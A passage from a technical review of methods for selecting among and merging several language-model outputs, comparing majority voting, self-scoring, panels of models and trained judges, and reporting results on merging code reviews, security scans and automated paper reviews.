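Universal self-consistency puts all the candidates into a single prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the others. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for free text, where software can't count matching answers. With eight candidates from Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for a plurality vote. On TruthfulQA, a model trained to grade free-text answers rated 67.7% of the selected answers truthful, compared with 62.1% of greedy answers.

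The prompt asks about consistency because Chen, Aksitov and colleagues expected that to be easier to assess than correctness. The model therefore reads the outputs and tries to pick the most common answer, whether or not it is right. The prompt can also use other criteria. When it asked for the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, the overlap in wording with a human-written summary rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on a standard scale.

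How carefully a model compares the candidates may depend on the task. In two examples printed in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025), a model given this kind of prompt worked through the mathematics answers step by step, but went straight to a conclusion when the candidates were programs. The method also adds delay because, as Oh and Lee point out, the model has to read a new prompt containing every candidate and can't reuse the computations it stored while writing them.

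### Self-scoring against a vote and a panel

Liu drew twelve answers per question from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0.8, and compared three ways of choosing among them. The first was a plurality vote, and the second was self-scoring with the prompt described above. The third used a panel of three other models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5), which each solved the question once without seeing the candidates. A candidate got a point for each panel member that reached the same answer, and ties went to the answer that appeared most often among the twelve.

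| Test (questions) | Vote (%) | Self-scoring (%) | Panel (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

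Self-scoring did worse than the vote on five of the seven tests, tied on one, and was ahead on MMLU-Pro by one question in 1,000. The difference on AIME 2024 is only two questions, so the larger tests are better evidence. Self-scoring got about 22 fewer questions right on OlympiadBench and ten fewer on MATH-500. When Liu repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 writing and scoring the candidates, self-scoring tied with the vote on both AIME tests and was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower on the other five.

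Liu concludes that a model cannot judge its own outputs, which goes further than the evidence supports. Liu tested only one prompt, and the model read each candidate only once. Liu acknowledges that tournaments or debate might narrow the gap, but argues that no prompt can remove the blind spots a judge shares with the writer.

Liu also gave the same candidates to four separately trained verifiers, which are models built to grade reasoning. On AIME 2024, one verifier matched the panel at 56.7%. On GPQA Diamond, all four scored below the vote, between 26.8% and 32.3%. Self-scoring therefore can't have failed there only because the model was judging its own outputs.

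The GPQA results are also surprisingly low. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and in Althoubi's study the much smaller Gemma-3-12B got 38.6%, more than a vote among twelve answers from Qwen3-235B. The wrong answers Liu quotes from this test contain words and units instead of option letters, so the models may not have been choosing among the options. Liu found two cases in which the grader had rejected a correct answer because of its format. If there were many more, the seven-point gap between self-scoring and the vote on this test is weak evidence that either method is better.

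Part of the panel's lead comes from its members' ability to solve the problems. They contribute three new attempts rather than judging the candidates, and at least one member is much stronger on some tests. A vote among DeepSeek-V3.2's own answers scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 36.7% for Qwen3-235B. AIME 2024 was also the only test on which the panel closed the whole selection gap. On GPQA, it closed 2.6 of 19.7 points.

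*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with many more candidates, using 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks. Self-verification scored 78.1%, 43.1%, 82.0% and 69.5%. Its average was 68.2% (the paper prints 66.9%), compared with 68.4% for a single answer and 72.2% for a vote. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of questions.

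The paper's own method, Weaver, reached 87.7% by combining the verdicts of 33 judges and reward models. It gives more weight to the more accurate ones, and estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree with one another, using known answers for only about 1% of the questions. This works if the judges' errors are independent of one another, given whether an answer is right. A plain average of ten highly rated reward models scored only 69.1%, so adding judges is not enough. The paper also describes grouping questions by the share of right answers among the candidates. That requires an answer key, so if the 87.7% depends on this grouping, users without a key should expect a lower score.

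### Measuring shared error

To explain why different models select better together, Liu measured how often they fail on the same questions. The *error correlation* $\rho$ between two solvers is 1 if they miss exactly the same questions, and 0 if knowing where one fails doesn't help to predict where the other will. If both have error rate $e$, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

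$$e + \rho\,(1-e)$$

Averaged over five benchmarks, $\rho$ was 0.68 between runs of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers. At an error rate of 0.5, a second run of the same model would be wrong on 84% of the questions that the first run got wrong, and a model from another developer would be wrong on about 74%.

Like Bay and Yearick's correlation, this measure partly reflects differences in difficulty between questions. It also counts two wrong answers as a shared failure even when they differ, although a vote can still produce the right answer when the wrong ones are scattered. Liu therefore adds a second measure, $s$, the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong one.

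Together they give the *shared-error floor*, the share of questions on which all $M$ members of a panel agree on the same wrong answer. If $a$ is their average accuracy and $k = 1/\rho - 1$, the floor is

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}$$

The product is the chance that all $M$ are wrong, and $s^M$ is the chance that, if they are, they all give the common wrong answer. For four members with $a = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the chance that all are wrong is 0.19, compared with 0.03 if their errors were independent. With $\rho = 0.5$, the floor is 0.01 at $s = 0.5$ and 0.12 at $s = 0.9$.

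For panels of four different models, Liu measured floors of zero on both AIME tests, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 4.0% on OlympiadBench. The floor on MMLU-Pro was 14.3%, partly because wrong answers are more likely to coincide when there are only ten options. Apart from the two grading errors, all four models gave the same wrong answer on four GPQA questions. In one, every model gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

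Using different models doesn't always reduce shared error enough to matter. Liu compared voting across different models with voting across repeated runs of one model, at the same average accuracy. Using different models added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but the effect on AIME 2025 and GPQA ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

### A judge that overrules correct votes

A judge can be better than chance and still make the final result worse. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with plans for disaster response. Each plan states which of 26 mapping and image-analysis tools to run, and which output to feed into which tool. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B typically wrote 32 or 34 plans for each of 183 tasks, and the most common plan was selected. There were three ways of generating plans, each used in one run of GPT-4o-mini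 and two of Qwen, which gave nine sets of candidates. In each set, there were 18 to 34 tasks where at least one candidate was correct but the vote selected a wrong one.

GPT-4o then chose among the three most common plans for each task, given the tools' specifications but not the vote counts. GPT-4o had not written the plans, so this isn't strictly same-model selection, but the same risk arises whenever a judge can overrule a vote. It corrected 90 wrong votes but overturned 175 right ones, so correct selections across the nine sets fell from 1,141 to 1,056 out of 1,647.

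The vote was wrong on 181 tasks where one of the three plans was correct. GPT-4o picked the correct plan on 90 of these, while random choice would have picked it on about 66. But the vote was right on 638 tasks that had competing plans, and GPT-4o overturned the vote on 27% of those. To break even, it would have had to overturn fewer than 14%.

Letting GPT-4o overrule the vote only when it was close removed most of the harm but didn't produce a reliable gain. The best cut-off for a close vote added four correct selections, but the researchers had found it by trying several on the same data. When they chose the cut-off on some runs and tested it on others, the net result was one fewer correct selection.

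Sampling new plans wouldn't have solved the problem. In two separate runs of Qwen3.5-9B with plain repeated sampling, a wrong plan beat a correct one on the same 25 tasks, and on 24 of them the wrong plan was the same in both runs. Human reviewers confirmed a real planning mistake in 57 of 60 such cases, across both models, so strict grading doesn't explain the failures.

### Why judges choose wrong answers

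If a model has wrongly learned that a library function starts counting at 1, it will write reviews based on that error and then judge them correct. Its approval is then weak evidence that a review is right, as the formula for an imperfect judge showed, and asking it again doesn't help. A missing file causes the same problem, but the project can fix this by giving the judge the file that the reviewers lacked.

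Features unrelated to correctness can also sway a judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges are sensitive to a candidate's position and that reward models tend to favour longer answers. In the workflow experiment, 53% of GPT-4o's wrong overrides replaced the winning plan with one with more steps, compared with 28% of its corrections. A reviewer model that favours length would pick a long review full of doubtful warnings over a short, accurate one.

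The order of the candidates had little effect on average accuracy in universal self-consistency. When Chen, Aksitov and colleagues shuffled the candidates into five random orders, accuracy on GSM8K had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across the orders. The model could still have chosen differently on individual questions, since losses on some questions can cancel gains on others. Repeating the choice in several orders would reduce the effect of a candidate's position, but not of its length.

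A judge that reads all the candidates at once can perform worse when there are too many. With universal self-consistency, accuracy on GSM8K fell when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16, and the model chose the most common answer less often. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues suggest that the model handled long prompts poorly and miscounted. Newer models handle long inputs better, but code reviews are much longer than solutions to school mathematics problems.

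A judge can also follow the majority too readily. Yang and colleagues found that when the majority was wrong on GSM8K but a minority was right, an ordinary judge chose the right answer only 6.7% of the time. It also rejected the majority answer in 10.4% of the cases where that answer was right. Hiding the vote counts, as in the workflow experiment, keeps them from swaying the judge, but it also removes useful evidence, because the most common answer is right more often than not.

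Some researchers have found that judges prefer text they wrote themselves. That preference can't by itself explain a bad choice among candidates that all come from the same model. If a model adds two points to every answer it wrote, and it wrote all twelve, the ranking stays the same. A uniform bonus can still do harm on a ten-point scale, because scores of 8 and 9 would both become 10 and the judge could no longer tell them apart. Otherwise, the bonus changes the winner only if it varies between candidates, for example by being larger for answers in the model's most typical style. Even a uniform bonus also makes the model too lenient when it has to pass or fail a single answer.

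### Evidence that self-checking can work

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers with a sum of 47 and a product of 510 takes some searching, but checking 17 and 30 takes only an addition and a multiplication. If a code review claims that a loop skips the last entry in a list, a model can check this by tracing the loop on a list of three entries. Checking that the review missed nothing is harder because the model has to review the code again.

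Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, got large gains from self-checking by using a lot of compute for it. They drew 200 answers per question from Gemini 1.5 Pro, then asked the same model many times whether each answer was correct and averaged the verdicts. If several answers had averages within 0.05 of the highest, the model compared each pair of them repeatedly, and the answer that won the most comparisons became the final answer.

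| Test (questions) | One answer | Vote of 200 | Self-checking of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Each figure is the number of right answers from a single run, because repeating the experiment would have been expensive. Even so, the gains over the vote on the two LiveBench tests are large, at 17 and 22 more right answers.

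One AIME question shows why the number of checks matters. The right answer, 601, appeared once in 200 attempts, and 98% of the checks approved it. The most common answer, 1, was wrong. It appeared 124 times, and about a third of the checks approved it. Another wrong answer appeared 11 times, and 76% of the checks approved it. With one check per attempt, dozens of wrong solutions would have passed along with the right one. Averaging many checks separated them, but only because the model did not make the same mistake on every check.

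Direct comparison also helps, because models often overlook a mistake but can recognise it when told where to look, and the step where two solutions diverge is a good place to look. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi also found that it helped to have the model rewrite a solution as a formal proof, with separate numbered claims, before checking it.

On questions where at least one candidate was right, the model also chose a right answer more often as the number of candidates grew. The researchers think this is because a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer with clear and complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. By contrast, best-of-n with a poor scorer can get worse as candidates are added.

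These results are hard to reconcile with the failure of self-verification on Llama 3.3 70B, since that test also used many candidates. Differences in the models, prompts or questions could explain the conflict. The conflict with Liu is smaller, because one score per candidate from a simple prompt is close to the unaided checking that Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi found to be weak. Their positive results come from an older model that didn't reason at length before answering, so a current reasoning model, which already checks much of its work while writing, might gain less.

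The kind of question also matters. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested five small models on multiple-choice questions. Each model picked an option and then judged whether its answer was true or false, and its confidence was the probability it gave to "true". Phalod measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

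| Model | Test | Confidence from the answer's average token probability | Confidence from self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

Self-checking helped Qwen2.5-7B much more on ARC-Challenge, which consists of difficult science questions, than on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. This fits the idea that a model can catch its slips but not its false beliefs, although Phalod warns against assuming that two tests cleanly separate these kinds of error. Rewording the checking prompt also raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

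These figures come from ranking answers to different questions. A model could get a high AUROC just by recognising which questions are easy, even if it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one on the same question. The figures are therefore better evidence for using self-checks to decide when to ask a person than for using them to choose among five reviews.

### Judges trained to choose

Training can make a judge less dependent on the majority. Yang and colleagues trained their judge on disagreements in which the majority was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so it couldn't succeed by following the vote counts.

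On GSM8K questions where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the trained judge chose the correct answer ten times as often as the ordinary one. It rejected only 2.7% of correct majorities. Because it read only short extracts around each disagreement, it used 973 tokens per question, compared with 1,762 for a judge that read everything. The gain over majority voting was smaller with stronger models. On GSM8K, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with Llama-3B but only 0.4 to 0.7 with Qwen-7B, for which voting already scored above 92%.

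A trained judge can also be small. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to reproduce Weaver's combined scores, and it kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They tested it on held-out questions from the benchmarks used in training, so its accuracy on other kinds of question is uncertain.

### Selecting among long technical reports

There is less evidence on reports than on short answers. *Rosetta* (Sankaralingam, 2026) describes a system that reads a computer-architecture paper and writes a mathematical specification, a program that predicts the design's performance, and an explanation in plain English. Claude Opus 4.5 performs the whole process three times per paper, and a selector based on the same model picks one run. The selector first executes each program and disqualifies the runs whose programs crash, then compares the remaining runs on insight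 and completeness.

The selector caught some serious errors. One run predicted performance five to six times higher than the paper had reported, yet its explanation described this as a successful validation. Another run's program crashed, but its explanation still reported results. In both cases the selector chose a different run.

This case report does not compare the selector with picking a run at random. Independent researchers rated the selected runs highly on 12 papers, but they did not rate the rejected runs, so their ratings can't show how much the selector improved the results. In a larger study of 97 papers, the same selector both chose the runs and supplied the quality scores, so those scores are subject to the winner's curse.

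### When to let a judge overrule the vote

Whether a judge improves on a vote depends on two rates. Suppose the vote is right on $c$ disputed questions, and on $r$ others it is wrong although a right candidate is available. If the judge overturns a share $y$ of the right votes and repairs a share $x$ of the wrong ones, it raises accuracy only when

$$\frac{c}{r} < \frac{x}{y}$$

| Judge and task | Right votes overturned, $y$ | Wrong votes repaired, $x$ | $x/y$ |
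|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, disaster plans | 27.4% | 49.7% | 1.8 |
| Ordinary judge, GSM8K | 10.4% | 6.7% | 0.6 |
| Trained judge, GSM8K | 2.7% | 65.4% | 24 |

For the disaster plans, the vote was right 3.5 times for every wrong vote that GPT-4o could have repaired, so GPT-4o's ratio of 1.8 was too low to break even. The trained judge on GSM8K could have broken even with 24 right votes for every repairable one. A judge has to overrule the vote less readily when the vote is more accurate.

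A same-model selector is most likely to reach a good ratio when mistakes vary from run to run and each claim can be checked without relying on the belief behind it, such as by tracing a loop or running a program. Repeated checks and direct comparisons can then reveal errors. Selection is likely to fail when the same misconception or missing file affects every run, or when the judge has to form one overall impression of many long candidates.

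A project can estimate both rates by having people grade the candidates for a sample of its own code changes. In the code-review example, the model should be given the relevant files and check the disputed claims about the loop one at a time against the code, instead of picking one whole review.

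## Merging several code reviews into one report

A project that decides about each finding separately can keep everything that any run reported, or only what several runs agree on.

Suppose that a code change contains one defect, which each run reports with probability 0.3. There are also 20 false alarms that the model might raise, each with probability 0.1 per run. If one run makes a given finding with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ runs makes it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, and at least two do with probability

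$$1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

| What the final report contains | Chance that it includes the defect | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 30% | 2.0 |
| Everything from five runs | 83% | 8.2 |
| Findings from at least two of five runs | 47% | 1.6 |
| Findings from at least three of five runs | 16% | 0.2 |
| Findings from at least three of ten runs | 62% | 1.4 |

Keeping every reported issue catches the defect most often, but the programmer has to read four times as many false alarms. The two-of-five rule catches the defect more often than a single run and produces fewer false alarms, and the three-of-ten rule does better still.

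These figures assume that runs on the same code change are independent and that the software recognises when two reviews describe the same problem. They also depend on how the false alarms are spread across runs. If the model raised the same two false alarms in every run, a single review would still contain two, but no threshold would remove them.

### Ten reviews merged by one model

Zeng and colleagues tested merging on SWR-Bench, a set of 1,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for substantial changes in 500 of them, and the other 500 had no known problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each discussion three times, each time listing what the reviewers had asked for. The researchers kept a pull request only if the three lists agreed, and two people then checked each one. This left about 950 known problems.

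A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores the reviews. It splits each review into separate findings and checks whether any finding identifies each known problem. *Recall* is the share of known problems that the reviews identify, *precision* is the share of findings that match a known problem, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A finding that matches no known problem counts as a false alarm, as does every finding on the 500 clean changes. On a sample of 100 reviews, human experts and scoring models agreed closely about which problems a review had identified.

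A single run of Gemini 2.5 Flash finds about 130 of these problems, but only 27 turned up in all five runs of one model. The overlap may be small partly because each review is short. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 1.3 findings per pull request, and it found 38% of the known problems in changes with one known problem, but only 9% in changes with five or more.

Merging ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same model doing the merging, raised recall from 13.91% to 30.44% and F1 from 15.25% to 21.91%. The precision of the merged reports follows from these two numbers:

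$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{21.91 \times 30.44}{60.88 - 21.91} \approx 17.1\%$$

A single review had a precision of 16.9%, so merging found more than twice as many problems at nearly the same precision. The programmer still has more to read, because false alarms rose from about 0.65 to 1.4 per pull request. The stable precision doesn't prove that the merging model recognised false alarms, because joining the ten lists and removing duplicates would also leave precision unchanged if true and false findings recurred equally often across them.

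Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.48% and cost $0.0037 per pull request. A single review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly less, 19.38%, and cost $0.0059. Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.84%. Going from five reviews to ten added only 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Zeng and colleagues recommend five. The reviews ran in parallel, so writing them took about 39 seconds regardless of their number. Merging then took 9 seconds for three reviews, 13 for five and 24 for ten.

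These precision figures may all be too low, because a valid finding that the human reviewers missed counts as a false alarm. But when the researchers read 100 false alarms about how the code behaves, they found that 48 arose because the model hadn't taken the surrounding code into account. One review warned that an operation would fail unless a variable had a certain type, although the change under review had just given it that type. Several runs can easily make this mistake, and a merging model will catch it only if it checks the code.

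### Three reviewers and a validator

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used more serious defects, taken from C++ changes that had caused real losses at a short-video company. The percentages in the results suggest there were 45 changes. Llama 3.1 405B reviewed each change either once or three times. The same model, as a "meta-reviewer", then merged the comments and was supposed to drop any that appeared in only one of the three reviews. In some tests, it also served as a validator, rereading the code and scoring each remaining comment again.

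The table shows the results when the reviewers saw the changed code together with the code that affects the variables it sets. The combined score works like F1.

| Reviewers | Validator | Key bugs caught (%) | Comments that were false alarms (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 26.7 | 83.3 | 20.6 |
| 3 | no | 31.1 | 87.8 | 17.5 |
| 1 | yes | 11.1 | 69.3 | 16.3 |
| 3 | yes | 20.0 | 75.4 | 22.1 |

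Using three reviewers instead of one caught two more bugs but also raised the share of false alarms, so the combined score fell. This is surprising because the rule drops comments that only one reviewer supports. Either the three reviewers often raised the same false alarms, or the meta-reviewer, which is a language model, did not apply the rule strictly.

The validator raised the score for three reviewers from 17.5 to 22.1, and Lu and colleagues call it essential. But it removed five of the 14 bugs that the three reviewers had caught. The researchers tried four ways of choosing which code to show the model, and in three of them, one reviewer without a validator scored higher than three reviewers with a validator. With only 45 bugs, small differences mean little, but the experiment gives no clear reason to use the extra reviewers.

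How many real bugs a validator discards depends on the model. With Mistral Large in every role, the validator kept all 12 of the bugs caught and slightly reduced false alarms. With the smaller Llama 3.1 70B, it kept only one of nine.

### Several reviews or one longer review

Newer models find more in a single run, which leaves less for merging to add. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds CRBugBench from about 1,000 changes that each introduced a bug into one of 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught about half of these bugs before the project accepted the change, and the rest were found later. The model explores the project without being told that there is a bug, then lists its findings in order of severity. It succeeds if the bug is among the top five.

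In the merging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote three or five independent reviews and then combined them into one ranked list. Another test used a single run with a "comprehensive" prompt, which encourages the model to report more findings and rank them, whereas the default prompt tells it to report only important ones.

| Method | Early-caught bugs found (%) | Later-caught bugs found (%) | Findings per review | Cost per review | Minutes |
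|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6 | 49.0 | 3.1 | $1.77 | 4 |
| Three reviews, merged | 68.0 | 53.6 | 3.9 | $6.31 | 17 |
| Five reviews, merged | 70.4 | 53.6 | 4.1 | $9.77 | 25 |
| One review, comprehensive prompt | 71.3 | 54.0 | 4.6 | $1.59 | 7 |

The last three columns average the two kinds of bug. Merging five reviews found about five percentage points more of the bugs than one review did, at more than five times the cost. A single review with the comprehensive prompt found at least as many as the merged reviews and cost less than one original review. So the model had apparently detected some bugs in a single run but left them out of its review, and merging recovered them at a much higher cost than changing the prompt.

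The comprehensive prompt doesn't help every model. Claude Opus 5 already listed about six findings per review by default, and with the prompt its results were 0.3 points better on one kind of bug and 1.8 points worse on the other. Yang and colleagues did not test merging with that model.

CRBugBench also doesn't measure false alarms, because it checks only whether a review finds the known bug. The merged lists were somewhat shorter than those from the comprehensive prompt, so they may have contained fewer false alarms. Merging five reviews made almost no difference for a programmer who reads only the first finding. For bugs caught early, the known bug came first in 44.1% of merged reviews and 43.5% of single reviews. For bugs caught later, the figures were 30.2% and 29.6%.

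The long delays are probably avoidable. They match the time needed to write the reviews one after another, plus about three minutes to merge them. Running the reviews in parallel, as in SWR-Bench, would reduce the total to less than ten minutes.

### Which findings recur

Security scans provide the most data on whether real problems recur more often than false alarms, because several groups have repeated the same scan and compared the findings. The findings vary a good deal between repeats. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three runs of the same prompt. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports that an average run found between 68% and 91% of the confirmed vulnerabilities that the same model found in two runs.

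In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Claude scan ten small JavaScript applications five times each. They compared the findings with those of Snyk Code, their company's rule-based scanner, which gives the same output every time. The counts below are pooled over the five configurations.

| Findings kept | Match the scanner | Don't match |
|---|---|---|
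| From at least one run | 158 | 161 |
| From at least two runs | 134 to 158 | 81 |
| From all five runs | 134 | 22 |

A two-of-five rule would remove half of the unmatched findings and at most 15% of the matched ones. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers counted findings. A finding matched the scanner if it named the same type of vulnerability, but two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they also named the same file and line. If two runs placed one unmatched problem on different lines, it counted as two findings, each appearing once.

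The benefit also varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 different unmatched findings, 37 of them in only one run. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five, all of which appeared in at least two runs, so the two-of-five rule would have removed none of them.

Even unanimous findings can be wrong. In one application, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but the reported function only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. In another application, all 25 runs reported the same kind of vulnerability and the scanner reported nothing, but Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right. A reviewer can tell these two cases apart by reading the function, but not by counting the runs that agree.

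In *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), ten reviewing agents all confirmed a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, but a single test then showed that it did not exist. In another project, the reviewers unanimously rejected a finding that later received an official vulnerability number. These agents were judging a claim someone else had made, so their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent discoveries would be.

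A real defect can also appear in only one of several reviews. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes a system in which one model searches for security bugs, reviews its own findings sceptically and tries to write a test that demonstrates each one. The system scanned a chip's security firmware five times using Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 25 distinct issues remained after review. Three of these appeared in every scan and 16 in only one.

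The firmware's maintainers checked the 24 findings from the first three scans, and all 24 were ultimately judged real. The findings covered 16 distinct issues, and the counts imply that 11 or 12 appeared in only one scan. Requiring an issue to appear in at least two of the three scans would therefore have discarded about 70% of the real issues. Six of the verdicts are less certain, because the maintainers disagreed and the researchers made the final decision. But the other 18 findings were real, so voting would have had few false alarms to remove.

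Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, ran a larger repetition test on an old version of Pillow, an image library. A program picked out 8,115 places in the code that resembled past vulnerabilities, and GPT-5-mini judged each place in ten separate scans. Each scan flagged between 125 and 147 places. Together the scans flagged 243 different places, 56 of them in all ten scans and 55 in only one. Each extra scan tended to add fewer new places, with the second adding 32 on average and the third 18. Five scans found 86% of the places that ten found.

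Nobody has confirmed most of these findings, but Pillow's developers have since fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version. The model judged the code containing only five of them. The ten scans reported four of the five at least once, but a typical scan reported just one. On average, each of the four therefore appeared in roughly a quarter of the scans, while the average flagged place appeared in more than half. If each scan has a one-in-four chance of reporting a vulnerability, there is only an 8% chance that at least five of ten scans will report it. Four vulnerabilities are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give a reason to distrust high thresholds. More scans would not have found the other 16, because the model never saw the code containing them.

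The changes of verdict also came in clusters. The model judged places in batches, and the 509 places whose verdicts switched between vulnerable and harmless came from 153 of the 1,345 batches. Because of this clustering, some reports will contain many more false alarms than others, although the average number stays the same.

### Findings that only one run makes

In the example at the start of this section, about 5% of the findings that appear in exactly one of five runs are real. The share rises to 17% for findings in two runs, 45% for three and 92% for all five. Dropping every single-run finding removes 6.6 false alarms on average but loses the defect 36% of the time. This avoids about 18 false alarms for each defect lost, which may be acceptable for minor bugs but not for security holes.

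The best threshold also depends on how much of the code is faulty. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared thresholds from 30% to 80% agreement among a group of different models. Higher thresholds generally improved accuracy on code that developers had already patched, but slightly reduced accuracy in detecting vulnerabilities.

A project can instead keep every finding and have a model check each one against the code. Suppose the checker accepts 90% of real findings and 20% of false alarms. Checking every finding from the five runs then leaves 1.6 false alarms on average, the same as the two-of-five rule, but the report includes the defect 75% of the time instead of 47%.

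Few checkers are known to be that good. *Mjolnir* also scanned firmware with 34 known bugs to measure how many the review step would wrongly reject. Gemini 4 Argon found 19 of the bugs and kept 17 of them after reviewing its own findings. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 18 but kept only 10, and one of the eight it rejected had an official vulnerability number. At Flash's rate, the chance of reporting the defect in the example would be 46%, no better than with the vote.

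Running a test is more reliable than asking for another opinion. When *Mjolnir* scanned two other chip-security projects, the maintainers confirmed all 15 findings with a working test and three of the four without one. A missing test is weak evidence against a finding, since some bugs show up only on real hardware. *Mjolnir* therefore rejects a finding after a failed test only if the attempt reveals a safeguard that prevents the attack.

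Voting and checking can also be combined. Cursor's Bugbot dropped bugs that only one of its eight passes had found, then used another model to check the rest for false alarms. *Building a better Bugbot*, a forum summary of Cursor's account, calls the vote surprisingly effective and says it dates from when models were weaker. Because the vote comes first, a real bug found by only one pass never reaches the checker.

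Checking findings before voting would avoid this loss. The report could then include every finding that passes the check, using the number of runs that reported each one only for ranking. In the code-review example, only one run reported the unclosed file, but a checker can confirm it by looking for a line that closes the file.

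## Paper reviews and model audits run several times

Several long reports on a paper or a language model have to be combined into one verdict, because a conference must accept or reject the paper and an auditor must say what is wrong with the model. A code review can instead list ten findings and let the programmer decide about each one.

### The Automated Reviewer of The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist is a system from the company Sakana AI that generates ideas for machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Its developers built an Automated Reviewer to grade these papers in bulk. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which uses o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, at every step.

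Software extracts the paper's text from its PDF. The model receives this text with the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes a review with strengths, weaknesses, questions, several scores (including an overall score from 1 to 10) and a decision to accept or reject. The software runs the same prompt five times to get five independent reviews.

The same model then acts as area chair, the person at a conference who weighs the reviewers' reports. It is prompted to be critical and cautious, find consensus and respect every reviewer's opinion. It merges the five reviews into a meta-review, which has the same format and contains the final decision.

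The printed prompt for this last step contains the five reviews and the guidelines, but not the paper. If four reviews praise an experiment and the fifth says it lacks a control group, the area chair can't check the paper to see which is right. It can only compare the reviews, and an instruction to find consensus favours the majority.

### Two accounts of what five reviews add

The developers' two published evaluations compare the reviewer's decisions with those of human committees at ICLR, another leading conference. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested an earlier version, based on GPT-4o, on 500 papers. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the model revised its own review over several rounds, and by another 2% when the prompt included an example review. Using five reviews and a meta-review did not change accuracy but could reduce variance, so a borderline paper would be more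 likely to get the same decision if the system ran again.

In 2026, Yamada and colleagues reported that the five-review version was the only technique they tried that consistently improved all six measures. The table shows five of those measures, with 95% confidence intervals. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.50.

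| Measure | One review | Three reviews | Five reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 ± 0.10 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.77 ± 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.65 ± 0.09 | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 0.69 ± 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.63 ± 0.11 | 0.66 ± 0.09 |
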